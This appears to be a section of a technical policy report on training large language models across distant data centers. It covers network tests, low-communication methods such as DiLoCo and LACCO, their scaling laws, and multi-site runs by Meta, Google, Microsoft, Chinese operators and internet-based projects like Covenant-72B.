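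The testbed also has spools of fiber up to 500 km long, but Li and colleagues report only the times of single exchanges over them. They sent messages between pairs of GPUs and ran all-reduces among 16 GPUs, eight in each cluster. Completion time rose linearly with distance, except for the largest all-reduce, of 2 gigabytes, which the engineers had to tune by hand beyond 100 km. They compared whole training configurations on the testbed with the clusters 10 km apart. All their results on how longer distances affect training come from simulation.

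The published results give the time per step only in charts, as a multiple of a baseline. With the dense model, the choice between data parallelism and pipeline parallelism across the buildings made little difference at low oversubscription. Beyond 1:4, data parallelism was clearly faster, and at 1:16 it took 28% less time per step. The scale on the chart of data-parallel runs ends at 1.25 times the baseline, so a sixteenfold cut in bandwidth lengthened the step by roughly a quarter at most compared with an unrestricted network.

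With the mixture-of-experts model, pipeline parallelism was instead faster beyond 1:4, and at 1:16 with 128 experts it took about half as much time per step as data parallelism.

Data-parallel traffic grows with the number of experts in a mixture-of-experts model, while pipeline traffic doesn't. Going from 16 experts to 128 makes the experts' part of the gradient eight times larger. Each token still passes through only a few experts, so the chips have hardly any more computing to do while the larger gradient is being sent. In the simulations, mixture-of-experts layers also took longer to compute than dense ones, so more of the pipeline's traffic could be sent during computation.

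For dense models, the batch size can change whether data parallelism or pipeline parallelism performs better. Li and colleagues reduced the batch from 176 sequences to 8 while keeping four sequences in each microbatch. Data parallelism performed better with 44 microbatches per step, the two methods performed equally at 22, and pipeline parallelism performed better below that. Large runs tend to favor data parallelism because a pipeline needs at least as many microbatches as it has stages.

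周 and colleagues don't distinguish between dense and mixture-of-experts models. Their design always puts pipeline parallelism on the long links because, they argue, it needs tens of gigabits per second, while data parallelism among a thousand chips needs hundreds.

Li and colleagues report speedups of up to 64.62% for ScaleAcross Explorer, a program that searches for the best configuration, over settings that Meta's engineers had tuned by hand, on the same narrowed link. The percentages are reductions in time per step, so 64.62% means about 2.8 times as fast. They also report speedups of up to 37.59% over Sailor, an earlier program for the same task that doesn't divide the work within a pipeline stage as finely. Neither comparison uses a single site as the baseline, so a state can't use them to estimate what it would lose by spreading its chips across sites, but they show how much a bad configuration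 can slow training. In a simulation of 100,000 GPUs, where the engineers had already chosen the right arrangement, the program saved only 1% to 8%.

### Simulated distance, packet loss and congestion

Li and colleagues studied runs of production size with a packet-level simulator that Meta also uses in its own operations. In a simulated run of a dense model on 100,000 GPUs, they raised the delay between buildings from 50 microseconds to 1 millisecond, the delay of about 200 km of fiber. Each training step took 7% longer with data parallelism between buildings and 10% longer with pipeline parallelism.

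These results assume no packet loss. Li and colleagues observed that packet loss between Meta's regions was more than 20 times the rate within a building. Under the usual protocol for fast transfers between GPUs, when a packet is lost, the sender resends everything that followed it. On a 400-gigabit port with a round trip of 2 milliseconds, that can be up to 100 megabytes. In the simulation, losing one packet in 5,000 raised the 7% penalty for 200 km to 30% and the 10% penalty to 93%. At the short distance, even a loss rate ten times higher caused a penalty of only a few percent.

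The operators built their networks to avoid this problem. GeoPipe's team used optical equipment with large buffers and flow control, which pauses senders before a buffer overflows. When the team halved the speed of one switch port during a test, the network resent no packets. A state that used ordinary shared lines would lack this protection, and packet loss may partly explain why NTT's runs over the internet were so slow.

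In China Telecom's 120 km trial, losing a single 800-gigabit wavelength on the optical link reduced computing efficiency by more than 40%, and Developing Telecoms reports that an interruption of more than 100 milliseconds could halt training. China Telecom therefore installed equipment that reroutes traffic within 50 milliseconds.

Load balancing becomes harder with distance. Inside a data center, switches often spread the packets of one message over all available paths, and the receiving network card tracks those that arrive out of order. One of Nvidia's cards can track 512 packets per connection, about 2 megabytes. With a delay of 1 millisecond, this limits a connection to 16 Gbit/s. In the simulation, a training step then took up to 11% longer than with the older method of assigning each connection to one path. Opening more connections removes most of the difference.

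Congestion control matters less, at least when a single job has the network to itself. The usual method slows senders when switches report growing queues, but over a long link the reports arrive late. In Li and colleagues' simulation, turning it off made training at most 1.5% faster. Congestion control would probably matter more if other jobs shared the network. *MatchRDMA* (2026), a simulation of links from 1 to 1,000 km, compares a conventional scheme with two that acknowledge data early so that the sender keeps transmitting. Distance affected throughput much less with early acknowledgment.

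Long-distance traffic also competes with local traffic in the switches where it enters a data center. *Avoiding Cross-Datacenter Collective Congestion via Disaggregated Buffering* (2026) proposes extra buffers to handle this and models two data centers with one-way delays of 5 to 30 milliseconds. At delays of up to 20 milliseconds, or about 4,000 km, the data exchanges mostly overlapped with computing and so added little time. At longer delays, engineers would have to rearrange the work.

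### Distance compared with bandwidth

Bandwidth matters more than distance in these tests, most clearly in NTT's runs. Adding the delay of 3,000 km to the dedicated link raised the training time from 1.005 to 1.07 times that of a single site. Moving from the dedicated link to the internet at 35 km raised it to 4.66 times. The internet runs differ in more than bandwidth, and six chips are a very small cluster. However, Bonato, Rastegari and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers*, reach a similar result with a different method. They recorded the communication of jobs on up to 4,096 GPUs and calculated how the running time would change with the network. For Llama 70B, a dense model, running time depended mainly on bandwidth, and latency mattered only when it was very high. Their calculations concern the network inside a cluster and give a lower limit on running time.

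Distance can still greatly slow a badly arranged run. In the 1,024-chip rings that Li and colleagues simulated, the software started 62 exchanges per step, and a 1-millisecond delay made data-parallel steps several times longer, judging by the chart's scale. A hierarchical all-reduce avoids most of this slowdown by sending fewer, larger messages over the long link, and a state could adopt it without buying any equipment. Software changes cannot make up for a missing link unless the sites synchronize less often.

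Training slows gradually as the distance between sites grows. Narrower links slow it little until exchanging data takes longer than computing, after which halving the bandwidth nearly doubles the time per step. The tests with dedicated links seem not to have reached that point, in part because they used few chips to train large models.

China Telecom's 500 km run shows how much the number of chips matters. Its 3.2 Tbit/s link could send the gradient of the 177-billion-parameter model in 0.9 seconds. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so 1,024 H100s at 50% utilization would need about 21 seconds for a batch of 10 million tokens, which leaves ample time for the exchange. With a dense trillion-parameter model and 50,000 H100s, the same batch would take 2.4 seconds, and sending the gradient over the same link would take 5 seconds. Even with perfect overlap, the chips would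 be idle more than half the time. The 97% to 99% that the operator reported therefore doesn't carry over to a frontier run unless the state also widens the link.

Oversubscription ratios aren't comparable between clusters of different sizes, because the bandwidth left at a given ratio grows with the number of GPUs while a given model's gradient stays the same size. With 400-gigabit ports, a ratio of 1:16 leaves 1.6 Tbit/s for 64 GPUs and 1,250 Tbit/s for 50,000.

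The tests also provide little evidence about runs across many sites. None of the hardware tests joined more than three sites, and 周 and colleagues write that developers of large models usually use no more than three to keep the system manageable. When Li and colleagues simulated the same run with fewer GPUs per building, and therefore more buildings, performance fell more with pipeline parallelism than with data parallelism because more neighboring pipeline stages were in different buildings.

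## Experiments with training methods that synchronize rarely

Low-communication training can cut the traffic between a state's sites a hundredfold or more, but in most tests the finished model is slightly worse than one trained synchronously on the same text. Researchers usually measure this difference by comparing the models' loss, which is the average error of a model's predictions on text held back from training.

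### How DiLoCo works

Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, in 2023. One round goes as follows:

1. All sites start from the same parameters.
2. Each site trains on its own share of the data for H steps without contacting the others. These inner steps use an ordinary optimizer, usually AdamW.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the shared starting point. The result, called the outer gradient, is the sum of everything that changed in those H steps.
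4. The sites average their outer gradients with an all-reduce.
5. A second optimizer applies the average to the shared starting point. Every site now has the same parameters again, and the next round begins.

If θ is the starting point and θ_m is what site m has after H steps, then for M sites

**Δ = average of (θ − θ_m) over the M sites** and **new θ = OuterOpt(θ, Δ)**

Suppose one parameter starts at 10, and two sites move it to 9.0 and 9.4. The average decrease is 0.8, so plain averaging would set the parameter to 9.2. DiLoCo's outer optimizer adds momentum, so each update also carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds. In the DiLoCo experiments, this produced much better models than plain averaging.

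The outer gradient is as large as an ordinary gradient, but the sites send it only once every H steps, so traffic falls by a factor of H. The table shows how many days the exchanges add for the trillion-parameter model, which needs 185,000 steps and sends 16 terabits per exchange, if the chips sit idle during each exchange.

| Steps between exchanges (H) | 10 Gbit/s | 100 Gbit/s | 1 Tbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
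| 1 (synchronous) | 3,426 | 343 | 34 |
| 30 | 114 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 34 | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| 300 | 11 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, simulated the bandwidth needed to train a 405-billion-parameter model with 26-second steps. To keep the chips computing half the time, synchronous training needed 126.5 Gbit/s and DiLoCo with H = 100 needed 2 Gbit/s. To keep them computing 95% of the time, the two methods needed 324 and 34 Gbit/s respectively. DiLoCo's saving shrinks from about 60-fold to about tenfold, probably because the simulated synchronous run overlaps its exchanges with computing and basic DiLoCo does not. A larger cluster would finish each step sooner and need proportionally faster links.

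### From local SGD to LACCO

The idea of training copies of a model separately and then averaging them dates to at least 1993, when Mangasarian and Solodov published a version. Federated averaging (2017) used it to train on data that stays on users' devices. The simplest form, in which every copy takes several steps of plain gradient descent before averaging, became known as local SGD after a 2018 analysis by Sebastian Stich. DiLoCo adapted the idea to language models by using AdamW for each copy's steps between averages and momentum for the update that combines the copies. Its first tests were small, with models of 60 million to 400 million parameters on at most eight Nvidia A100s, according to *Accelerating Sharded Data Parallelism at Scale with Federated Learning* (2026).

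DiLoCo reduces total traffic but not the peak, because each site sends the whole outer gradient at once. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) divides the model into fragments and synchronizes them at different times. With 24 fragments and H = 24, a trillion-parameter model sends 0.67 terabits every step instead of 16 terabits every 24 steps. If a step takes five seconds, a 133 Gbit/s link between two sites is enough, whereas synchronous training needs 3.2 Tbit/s even if communication fully overlaps with computation. The sites also keep training while a fragment is in transit and merge the result a few steps later. Streaming DiLoCo reports almost no loss of quality with delays of up to five steps.

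Very slow links need communication to overlap with training for longer. Delayed DiLoCo (2025) allows the entire next round for sending the outer gradient, so each site applies an update that is one round old. Eager DiLoCo, from the same researchers, replaces the site's own part of that old update with its latest outer gradient. The sites then apply slightly different updates, so their copies of the model diverge, and the divergence grows with the number of copies.

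*LACCO* (Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) keeps two versions of the model at every site and alternates between them. While a site trains one version for H steps, the outer gradient from the other is in transit. All sites apply the same update, and none waits for the link. With four copies of a 500-million-parameter model and H = 30, the loss was 2.561, compared with 2.558 for synchronous training, 2.557 for DiLoCo, 2.576 for Eager DiLoCo and 2.675 for Delayed DiLoCo. At 0.5 Gbit/s, a round of 30 steps took 54 seconds, compared with 101 for DiLoCo. At 5 Gbit/s it took 53 seconds, compared with 57, so the method helps mainly when the link is very slow. It needs memory for a second set of parameters and optimizer data, most of which can be kept in the servers' ordinary memory.

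LACCO still requires the sites to keep pace with one another, so a broken or slow site delays the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, April 2026) removes that requirement. A central program running on ordinary processors collects model fragments from whichever sites are ready, so no site waits for another. It averages the fragments, giving more weight to sites that have processed more tokens, and sends the result back.

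The team, from Google DeepMind and Google Research, trained a 5-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens using eight copies. The model and a synchronously trained one scored about the same, averaging 69.8% and 70.1% on seven text benchmarks and 58.8% and 58.7% on seven benchmarks with images. The team also spread eight copies of a 12-billion-parameter model across four parts of the United States. Steps took about as long as in a single data center, while synchronous training over the same links was more than 10 to 20 times slower. The team calls that comparison somewhat contrived, because nobody had reserved extra bandwidth for the synchronous run. It published step times for this test but did not report the model's quality.

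### Compressing the updates

Sites can also send each number in the outer gradient with fewer bits. In tests by the Decoupled DiLoCo Team on a 2-billion-parameter model, going from 16 bits to 4 raised the loss by only 0.09%. The average text score barely changed, though the average score on image benchmarks fell from 36.6% to 34.4%. At 2 bits the loss rose by 32% and at 1 bit by 83%, and the models could barely answer questions about images. The team tried only a simple compression scheme and thinks more advanced ones might do better.

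Using four bits instead of 16 and setting H = 24 cuts traffic 96-fold. The trillion-parameter model would then need about 33 Gbit/s between two sites, and many commercial data centers can already buy connections that fast.

### Drift and averaging

Copies that train apart lose quality in two ways, one of which is drift. Each copy sees different data and builds up its own optimizer history, so over many steps the copies move in different directions, and their average may be worse than a model trained in one place. Drift grows with H, the number of steps between synchronizations. Kopyshevskiy and colleagues ran DiLoCo with four copies of a 134-million-parameter model, keeping the other settings fixed. The loss was about 2.96 for H between 10 and 30, then rose to 3.016 at H = 75, an increase of 1.9%.

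Charles and colleagues tested values of H from 1 to 300 and found that the loss rose more slowly with H in larger models. H = 1 gave the worst results, even though the copies had no time to drift. They concluded that large models can synchronize quite rarely.

The other loss comes from when the averaging happens. Synchronous training averages the gradients before the optimizer uses them, whereas DiLoCo runs a separate optimizer at each site and averages the resulting updates. The order makes no difference over a single step of plain gradient descent, but it matters with modern optimizers because they rescale the gradients. For example, if an optimizer gives every update a size of 1, gradients of 5 and −1 become updates of 1 and −1, which cancel. Averaging the gradients first gives 2, which becomes an update of 1. With a fixed total batch, adding copies of the model leaves each copy with fewer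 tokens and noisier gradients, so the mismatch grows.

Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026), in *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, separated the two effects by synchronizing after every step (H = 1), which leaves no time for drift. When they trained 64 copies of a 178-million-parameter model with AdamW, the loss was still 9.6% higher than with ordinary synchronous training, compared with 11.4% higher at H = 30. The comparison is imperfect because the two experiments used different outer optimizers, and with Muon as the inner optimizer the loss was higher at H = 1 than at H = 30. Still, most of AdamW's penalty with many copies seems to come from the number of copies. Somewhat faster links, which would let the state synchronize more often, would therefore reduce this penalty only a little. To reduce it substantially, the state would need links fast enough for full synchronous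 training, fewer copies or a better optimizer.

The optimizer makes a large difference. Belilovsky and colleagues trained 96 copies of a 512-million-parameter model with H = 30 and compared each optimizer's results with those of a synchronous run using the same optimizer.

| Inner optimizer | Synchronous loss | Loss with 96 copies | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2.646 | 2.958 | 12% |
| Muon | 2.586 | 2.787 | 7.7% |
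| SOAP | 2.563 | 2.676 | 4.4% |
| SPlus | 2.610 | 2.663 | 2.1% |

SPlus also discards the sizes of the updates, but it first rotates them into directions in which the noise is roughly independent, so the errors average out more evenly. The 2.1% figure somewhat understates the loss because it is relative to SPlus's own synchronous run, which was worse than SOAP's. A state with all its chips on one campus could use SOAP, and 96 copies with SPlus lose 3.9% compared with SOAP's synchronous run.

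Adjusting AdamW's settings can also help. AdamW divides each gradient by a running estimate of its usual size, which gets noisy with small batches. Belilovsky and colleagues average the estimate over more steps as the number of copies grows, so that it always covers the same number of tokens. AdamW's 12% penalty in the table remains even with this correction.

The outer step can also reduce model quality. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team found that the outer gradients of different copies were nearly at right angles. The average of 16 such vectors is only about a quarter as long as each one, so the outer optimizer takes steps that are too short. The team instead averaged the lengths and directions separately. With 16 copies of a 2-billion-parameter model, this raised the average text score from 52.7% to 54.5% and the image score from 28.2% to 33.6%.

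### The DiLoCo scaling laws

Scaling laws are formulas fitted to small training runs to predict the results of larger ones. Charles and colleagues fitted theirs to runs with up to eight copies of models from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, using 20 tokens per parameter and H = 30. They then trained models of 4 billion and 10 billion parameters to check the predictions. The table shows how much higher or lower DiLoCo's loss was than synchronous training's.

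| Parameters | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 335 million | +0.1% | +0.9% | +2.0% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | +0.2% | not tested |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

The penalty rises with the number of copies and mostly falls with model size. Training on 4 or 16 times as many tokens barely changed the comparison, which matters because frontier developers now train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

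Small differences in loss can take a lot of computing to make up. In the fit for synchronous training, loss is proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.0953. The number of tokens grows in proportion to the parameters, so computing grows with the square of model size. Making up for a 1% higher loss would therefore take about 23% more computing. By this conversion, the 1.1% penalty for eight copies at 2.4 billion parameters is equivalent to about 25% more computing, and the 0.3% penalty for four copies at 10 billion is equivalent to about 6%. The conversion gets less reliable for larger models, because loss probably can't fall below some minimum, and each further percent takes more computing as a model approaches it.

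Extrapolating to a frontier run with many copies gives conflicting answers. Charles and colleagues fitted one formula for loss to all their DiLoCo runs together:

**loss = 19.2 × N^−0.0985 × M^0.0116**

Here N is the number of parameters and M the number of copies. Each doubling of M raises the loss by about 0.8%, whatever the size of the model, so the loss would be 3.7% higher with 23 copies than with one, and 5.5% higher with 100. However, separate formulas fitted for each number of copies imply that the penalty shrinks as the model grows and eventually disappears. Under these formulas, four copies should reach a lower loss than synchronous training above several billion parameters, and eight copies above roughly 10 billion.

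The 10-billion-parameter run with four copies does not fit the second set of predictions, because its loss was 0.3% higher than with synchronous training. Charles and colleagues extrapolated the learning rate and batch size for that run instead of tuning them, which may explain part of the gap. They trained no larger model, so their results don't show whether the penalty keeps shrinking at larger sizes.

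How much worse DiLoCo does also depends on the baseline. DiLoCo with a single copy, which saves no traffic, had a lower loss than ordinary synchronous training at every size, because the outer momentum helps by itself. Against this stronger baseline, which a developer with one campus could also use, four copies at 10 billion parameters do 0.5% worse instead of 0.3%.

In DiLoCo, the best batch size grows with the number of model copies. With eight copies it is about twice as large as with one, so the run needs fewer exchanges. The best outer step size hardly depends on model size, so engineers can tune it on small models before the main run. *DistP* (2026) addresses how to transfer such settings to larger runs without further tuning, and *AutoLoCo* (2026) proposes adapting the timing of synchronization.

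### Failures, mixed chips and late arrivals

The Decoupled DiLoCo Team tested how well its method handles failures by simulating a fleet in which each chip fails once a year on average, a rate it calls aggressive. With 1.2 million chips, one would fail every 26 seconds. A synchronous run that could reorganize itself around failed chips did useful work 58% of the time, compared with 88% for eight independent copies. With 150,000 chips, the figures were 88% and 98%. That smaller gain, about 11% more useful computing, would roughly offset a loss penalty of half a percent.

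The chip counts come from a simulation. To see how failures affect the model, the team trained on about a thousand real chips and shrank the batch whenever chips failed in the simulation. Benchmark scores stayed about the same.

In another test, four copies ran on one type of Google TPU and four on another. The slowest copies were 18% slower than the fastest, and the team added 10% of artificial variation. When the central program waited for all eight copies, the chips did useful work only 84% of the time. When it went ahead as soon as one copy was ready, the chips were never idle, but the text score fell from 54.4% to 51.4% and the image score from 37.6% to 25.7%. Adding a short waiting period that uses only spare time kept the chips fully used and brought the scores back up to 55.3% and 37.0%. But 18% is small compared with the gap between chip generations, and engineers would have to give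 much slower sites smaller batches.

The method also allows sites to join during a run. The team started with four copies of a 2-billion-parameter model and had up to 12 more copies available for half of the run's computing. Training took 0.62 times as long as with four copies throughout, compared with a theoretical minimum of 0.5. A synchronous run that added chips in the same pattern took 0.80 times as long, and it was slower than with no extra chips when the additions at most doubled the fleet. A state could therefore start with its largest sites and add others as crews connect them. A new site first has to copy the parameters and optimizer data from another site. For a trillion-parameter model at 16 bits, this is about 48 terabits, which takes eight minutes to transfer at 100 Gbit/s.

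### Results after fine-tuning

Low-communication training might leave flaws that the pretraining loss doesn't reveal and that appear only when developers fine-tune the model to follow instructions and hold conversations. Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025) looked for such flaws in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, using nanochat, a small open-source training program by Andrej Karpathy. They trained a 550-million-parameter model on eight GPUs, each with its own copy, and synchronized the copies every 100 steps during pretraining.

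The model scored 0.179 on CORE, a collection of benchmarks for pretrained models, compared with 0.207 for the synchronous version. After fine-tuning, the gap was much wider. On ChatCORE, which measures performance as a chat model, it scored 0.016 against 0.119. On the MMLU knowledge test, it scored 25% against 33%, and guessing would give about 25% because the questions have four choices. When Acker and colleagues switched to synchronous training for the fine-tuning, the scores did not recover. They suggest that the copies' internal representations drifted apart in a way that later training can't repair, but they did not test this directly.

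The Decoupled DiLoCo Team replied that the model was already worse after pretraining, and that fine-tuning doesn't close such a gap. The team fine-tuned its own 5-billion-parameter models with the same recipe and found no collapse. DiLoCo scored 35.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the synchronous model scored 23.8%. On the harder knowledge test MMLU-Pro, DiLoCo scored 18.6% and the synchronous model scored 21.4%. A second DiLoCo model, trained with simulated failures, scored 28.7% on GSM8K, so chance probably explains part of these differences.

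The nanochat result looks more like a badly tuned run than a general limit. Acker and colleagues describe their gap in pretraining loss, about 0.15 to 0.20, as in line with the scaling-law study by Charles and colleagues, but that study measured a gap of only 0.045 at 550 million parameters with eight copies. Acker and colleagues synchronized every 100 steps instead of every 30, and took their settings from earlier papers rather than searching for the best ones. The result still matters because a state in a hurry would have little time to tune its settings and might discover only after pretraining that the model was poor.

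### How far the tests are from a frontier run

The table lists the largest runs in these studies that have a synchronous run for comparison. The compute figures are estimates based on six FLOP per parameter per token.

| Study | Parameters | Copies | Tokens | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles and colleagues | 10 billion | 4 | 200 billion | 1.2e22 FLOP |
| Decoupled DiLoCo Team | 5 billion | 8 | 1 trillion | 3e22 FLOP |
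| Decoupled DiLoCo Team | 9 billion | 8 | 141 billion | 8e21 FLOP |
| Belilovsky and colleagues | 512 million | 96 | 10 billion | 3e19 FLOP |
| Kopyshevskiy and colleagues | 500 million | 4 | 10 billion | 3e19 FLOP |

The largest of these experiments used about 1/1,700 as much compute as the biggest known run in 2024, which used 5e25 FLOP. The largest model in the table has 10 billion parameters, a hundredth as many as a trillion-parameter model. Covenant-72B, which was trained over the public internet, is closer to that size, with 72 billion parameters.

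There is even less evidence for mixture-of-experts models. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team trained two, with 2.8 billion and 3.8 billion active parameters. With eight copies, the smaller one averaged 67.9% on text, against 68.4% for the same model trained synchronously. The closeness of these scores mildly surprised the team, because each copy balances the work among its experts without seeing how the other copies do it.

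For a state with dozens or hundreds of facilities, the number of copies is the largest extrapolation from these experiments. Tests on models with billions of parameters go up to 16 copies, and the scores at 16 were slightly lower than at 8. The tests with 96 copies used models of half a billion parameters. However, several sites in one region with fast links between them can train synchronously and act as a single copy. A state with 200 facilities in eight well-connected regions would need only eight copies, about the number researchers have tested most.

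Each copy of the model must also fit in the memory of its chips. Training with AdamW requires storing the parameters and two running averages of the same size. For a trillion-parameter model at 16 bits per number, these take up 6 terabytes, the memory of 75 H100s, and the intermediate results of the computation need more. A data center with thousands of chips has ample room. By the same arithmetic, the 72-trillion-parameter model in Epoch AI's 23-site design would fill the memory of 5,400 H100s, far fewer than the roughly 110,000 newer GPUs at the smallest site. A facility with only a few dozen chips couldn't hold even the trillion-parameter model, so it would have to share a copy with nearby facilities over a fast link.

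## Large training runs that have spanned several sites

Google and Meta have trained models synchronously across several buildings or sites, using over a thousand times as much computation as the largest controlled experiments with infrequent synchronization. They have published little about how much the separation slowed training. Groups that train over the public internet publish far more, but their runs are hundreds of times smaller than those of the leading companies.

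### Meta's runs across buildings

Meta trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs in one building. For Llama 4, it used more than 100,000 GPUs in several buildings, according to Li and colleagues. The buildings exchange gradients at every step over links with one-eighth to one-third of the capacity available inside a building, and 11.3% of all traffic crosses those links.

Meta has not published the distance between the buildings, but they are probably close together. Within a building, 99% of messages arrive in 40 microseconds or less, compared with 85 between buildings. The extra 45 microseconds correspond to about 9 km of fiber, or half that if the figures are round trips.

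The links between buildings also had spare capacity. Switches mark packets when their queues grow, and they marked fewer than 0.01% of the packets between buildings, compared with 0.05% of those within a building. If each GPU had a 400-gigabit port, a building with 50,000 GPUs could send 2,500 Tbit/s to the others even with 1:8 oversubscription. For a trillion-parameter model with five-second steps, 100 Tbit/s would be enough to keep the efficiency factor at 0.97. A state with much narrower links therefore can't assume it would do as well as Meta.

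Li and colleagues describe GPU utilization in these runs as high but give no number. Their simulation of a similar job on 100,000 GPUs allows a rough estimate of the slowdown. They varied the capacity between buildings from unrestricted to a quarter of the usual level. The chart of the results only covers step times within 10% of the baseline, so the usual links probably reduced Meta's training speed by less than a tenth.

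Meta considers only methods that leave the results of training unchanged, because anything else would complicate the work of the teams that tune and debug the models. This rules out DiLoCo and lossy compression. Meta is still only planning to train across regions. Li and colleagues expect future models to need millions of GPUs, more than the power grid can support in one place, so Meta would have to use regions that may be over 200 km apart.

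### Google, OpenAI and Microsoft

Google trained its first Gemini models at several sites, with several clusters at each, according to Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud. Google's technical report describes groups of 4,096 TPUs, called superpods, each holding a copy of the model. The superpods trained synchronously using data parallelism, both within and between data centers. The largest model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, belongs to the same generation as GPT-4 and Llama 3, which Epoch AI puts at roughly 2e25 FLOP of training compute. Synchronous training between sites was therefore practical for a leading model by 2023. But Transformer notes that it's unclear how many sites Google used or how far apart they were.

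OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on several clusters because no single cluster had enough chips, according to its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, in a discussion quoted on the reference page *GPT 4.5*. A government with scattered chips might have to do the same. OpenAI's clusters may have been in neighboring buildings, though. A paper on the power demand of large training jobs, co-written by OpenAI staff, mentions jobs that use several data centers on the same grid, but that doesn't show how far apart the data centers are, because a grid can cover many states.

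Microsoft has said the most about linking distant regions. In November 2025, it announced in *Infinite scale* that a dedicated fiber network connected its Fairwater data center in Atlanta to another in Wisconsin. The sites are about 700 miles (1,100 km) apart, according to GeekWire, and Microsoft designed each for hundreds of thousands of GPUs. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says that linking sites will cut training jobs from months to weeks, but it doesn't name a model trained this way or give an efficiency figure.

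The two sites probably couldn't have trained a large model together when Microsoft made the announcement. Atlanta had begun operating the month before, but Wisconsin started up only in 2026, after the end of April, according to *ЦОД проекта Fairwater заработал в Висконсине*, an article in the Russian trade publication ServerNews. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, said nobody had really needed to train across regions yet. If he was right, Google's sites for Gemini may have been in a single region.

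Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud business, has said the network's bandwidth is up to 400 Tbit/s. At that speed, sending the gradient of a trillion-parameter model would take 0.04 seconds. Sending the gradient of Epoch AI's 72-trillion-parameter model would take 2.9 seconds, which would fit within a five-second step if sending and computing overlapped. However, 400 Tbit/s may be the total for the whole network, and the link between any two sites could have much less bandwidth.

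Microsoft also presents the network as a way to move different jobs between sites. One site could pretrain a model while another fine-tunes it or generates data. This needs much less bandwidth than a single synchronous run. OpenAI lists both Microsoft's Fairwater and an Oracle site in Abilene, Texas, among the places where it trains frontier models, but one run didn't necessarily use both. The CalcSnippets blog post *OpenAI’s 10GW Compute Push Is the Kind of Infrastructure Story* relays a statement by OpenAI that it trained GPT-5.5 at Abilene. If so, OpenAI was still using a single site for a leading model in 2026.

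| Developer | Distance between sites | Chips | Published efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (first Gemini models) | Undisclosed; several sites | Superpods of 4,096 TPUs; total undisclosed | No figure for the loss between sites |
| Meta (since Llama 4) | Undisclosed; probably under 10 km | Over 100,000 GPUs | "High", without a number |
| OpenAI (GPT-4.5) | Undisclosed; several clusters | Undisclosed | No figure |
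| Microsoft (Fairwater) | About 1,100 km | Hundreds of thousands of GPUs per site | No joint run announced |

### Chinese runs between cities

Chinese operators and laboratories report runs over much longer distances than the few kilometers Meta's probably covered, but with far fewer chips. China Telecom's runs over 120 km and 500 km each used about 1,000 chips. If those chips were as fast as H100s and ran at 50% utilization, three months of training would total about 4e24 FLOP, less than a tenth of the largest known run of 2024.

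The evidence for these runs varies in quality. The 120 km result appeared in a journal, though it also came from companies that sell this kind of network. The 500 km result rests on China Telecom's own announcement, and the 1,500 km run rests on a mention in a white paper.

All of these runs were tests of the network, and none of the accounts describes a leading model that resulted from one. Chinese developers may have trained larger models across several sites without publishing the details. Google trained Gemini across several sites and published few details, and Chinese companies have an extra reason for secrecy because export controls limit which chips they can buy.

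### Runs over the public internet

A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second. Epoch AI calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) at that speed would take about 5,000 years if the participants exchanged full gradients at every step. The projects in the table therefore send far less data, by synchronizing rarely, compressing what they send, or both. Most of the figures come from *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), which compares its run with earlier ones. The FLOP figures assume six operations per parameter per token.

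| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Computing | Hardware | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6e22 FLOP | Up to 112 H100s | 82.1% |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9e23 FLOP | – | – |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8e23 FLOP | Up to 160 B200s, more if peers added GPUs | 94.5% |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6e22 FLOP | 330 contributor nodes over the run, mostly consumer GPUs | – |

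INTELLECT-1, by the startup Prime Intellect, used DiLoCo with 8-bit numbers. Each group of eight GPUs trained for 38 minutes and then spent about eight minutes exchanging updates. On its capability index, Epoch AI estimates that the model scores about the same as a conventional model trained around the same time with a similar amount of computing, so the loss of quality seems to have been modest.

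Consilience, by Nous Research, synchronizes after every step but sends only the most important changes. It used almost five times as much computing as INTELLECT-1 but scored lower on most of the benchmarks that Lidin and colleagues ran. On the MMLU knowledge test it got 24%, about the same as guessing. The two projects also differ in data and settings, so the network may not be the cause of the lower scores.

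*Agora* describes Pluralis-8B, which was trained with pipeline parallelism between participants. The team divided the model into seven stages, and each worker held one. Workers compressed the data they passed between stages about a hundredfold. The machines varied widely in speed, and the run continued through 669 arrivals and 607 departures over 40 days. In smaller tests, training suffered only when fewer than about 85% of the workers took part in an exchange. Splitting the model this way could suit a state with many small facilities, because a site wouldn't need enough memory for the whole model.

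The run processed 4.2 tokens per trillion FLOP of the contributors' combined capacity, 63% of what a conventional group of H100s achieved. At the usual six FLOP per parameter per token, the pooled chips ran at about 22% of their peak speed and the H100s at about 34%. The 37% loss is large, but most of the contributors had home internet connections, and a state's data centers would have better ones.

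### Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B is the largest training run over the internet with detailed published results. Each participant provided a server with at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, and anyone with such hardware could join and leave at will. On average, 17 participants contributed to each update. They exchanged updates every 30 steps, as in DiLoCo.

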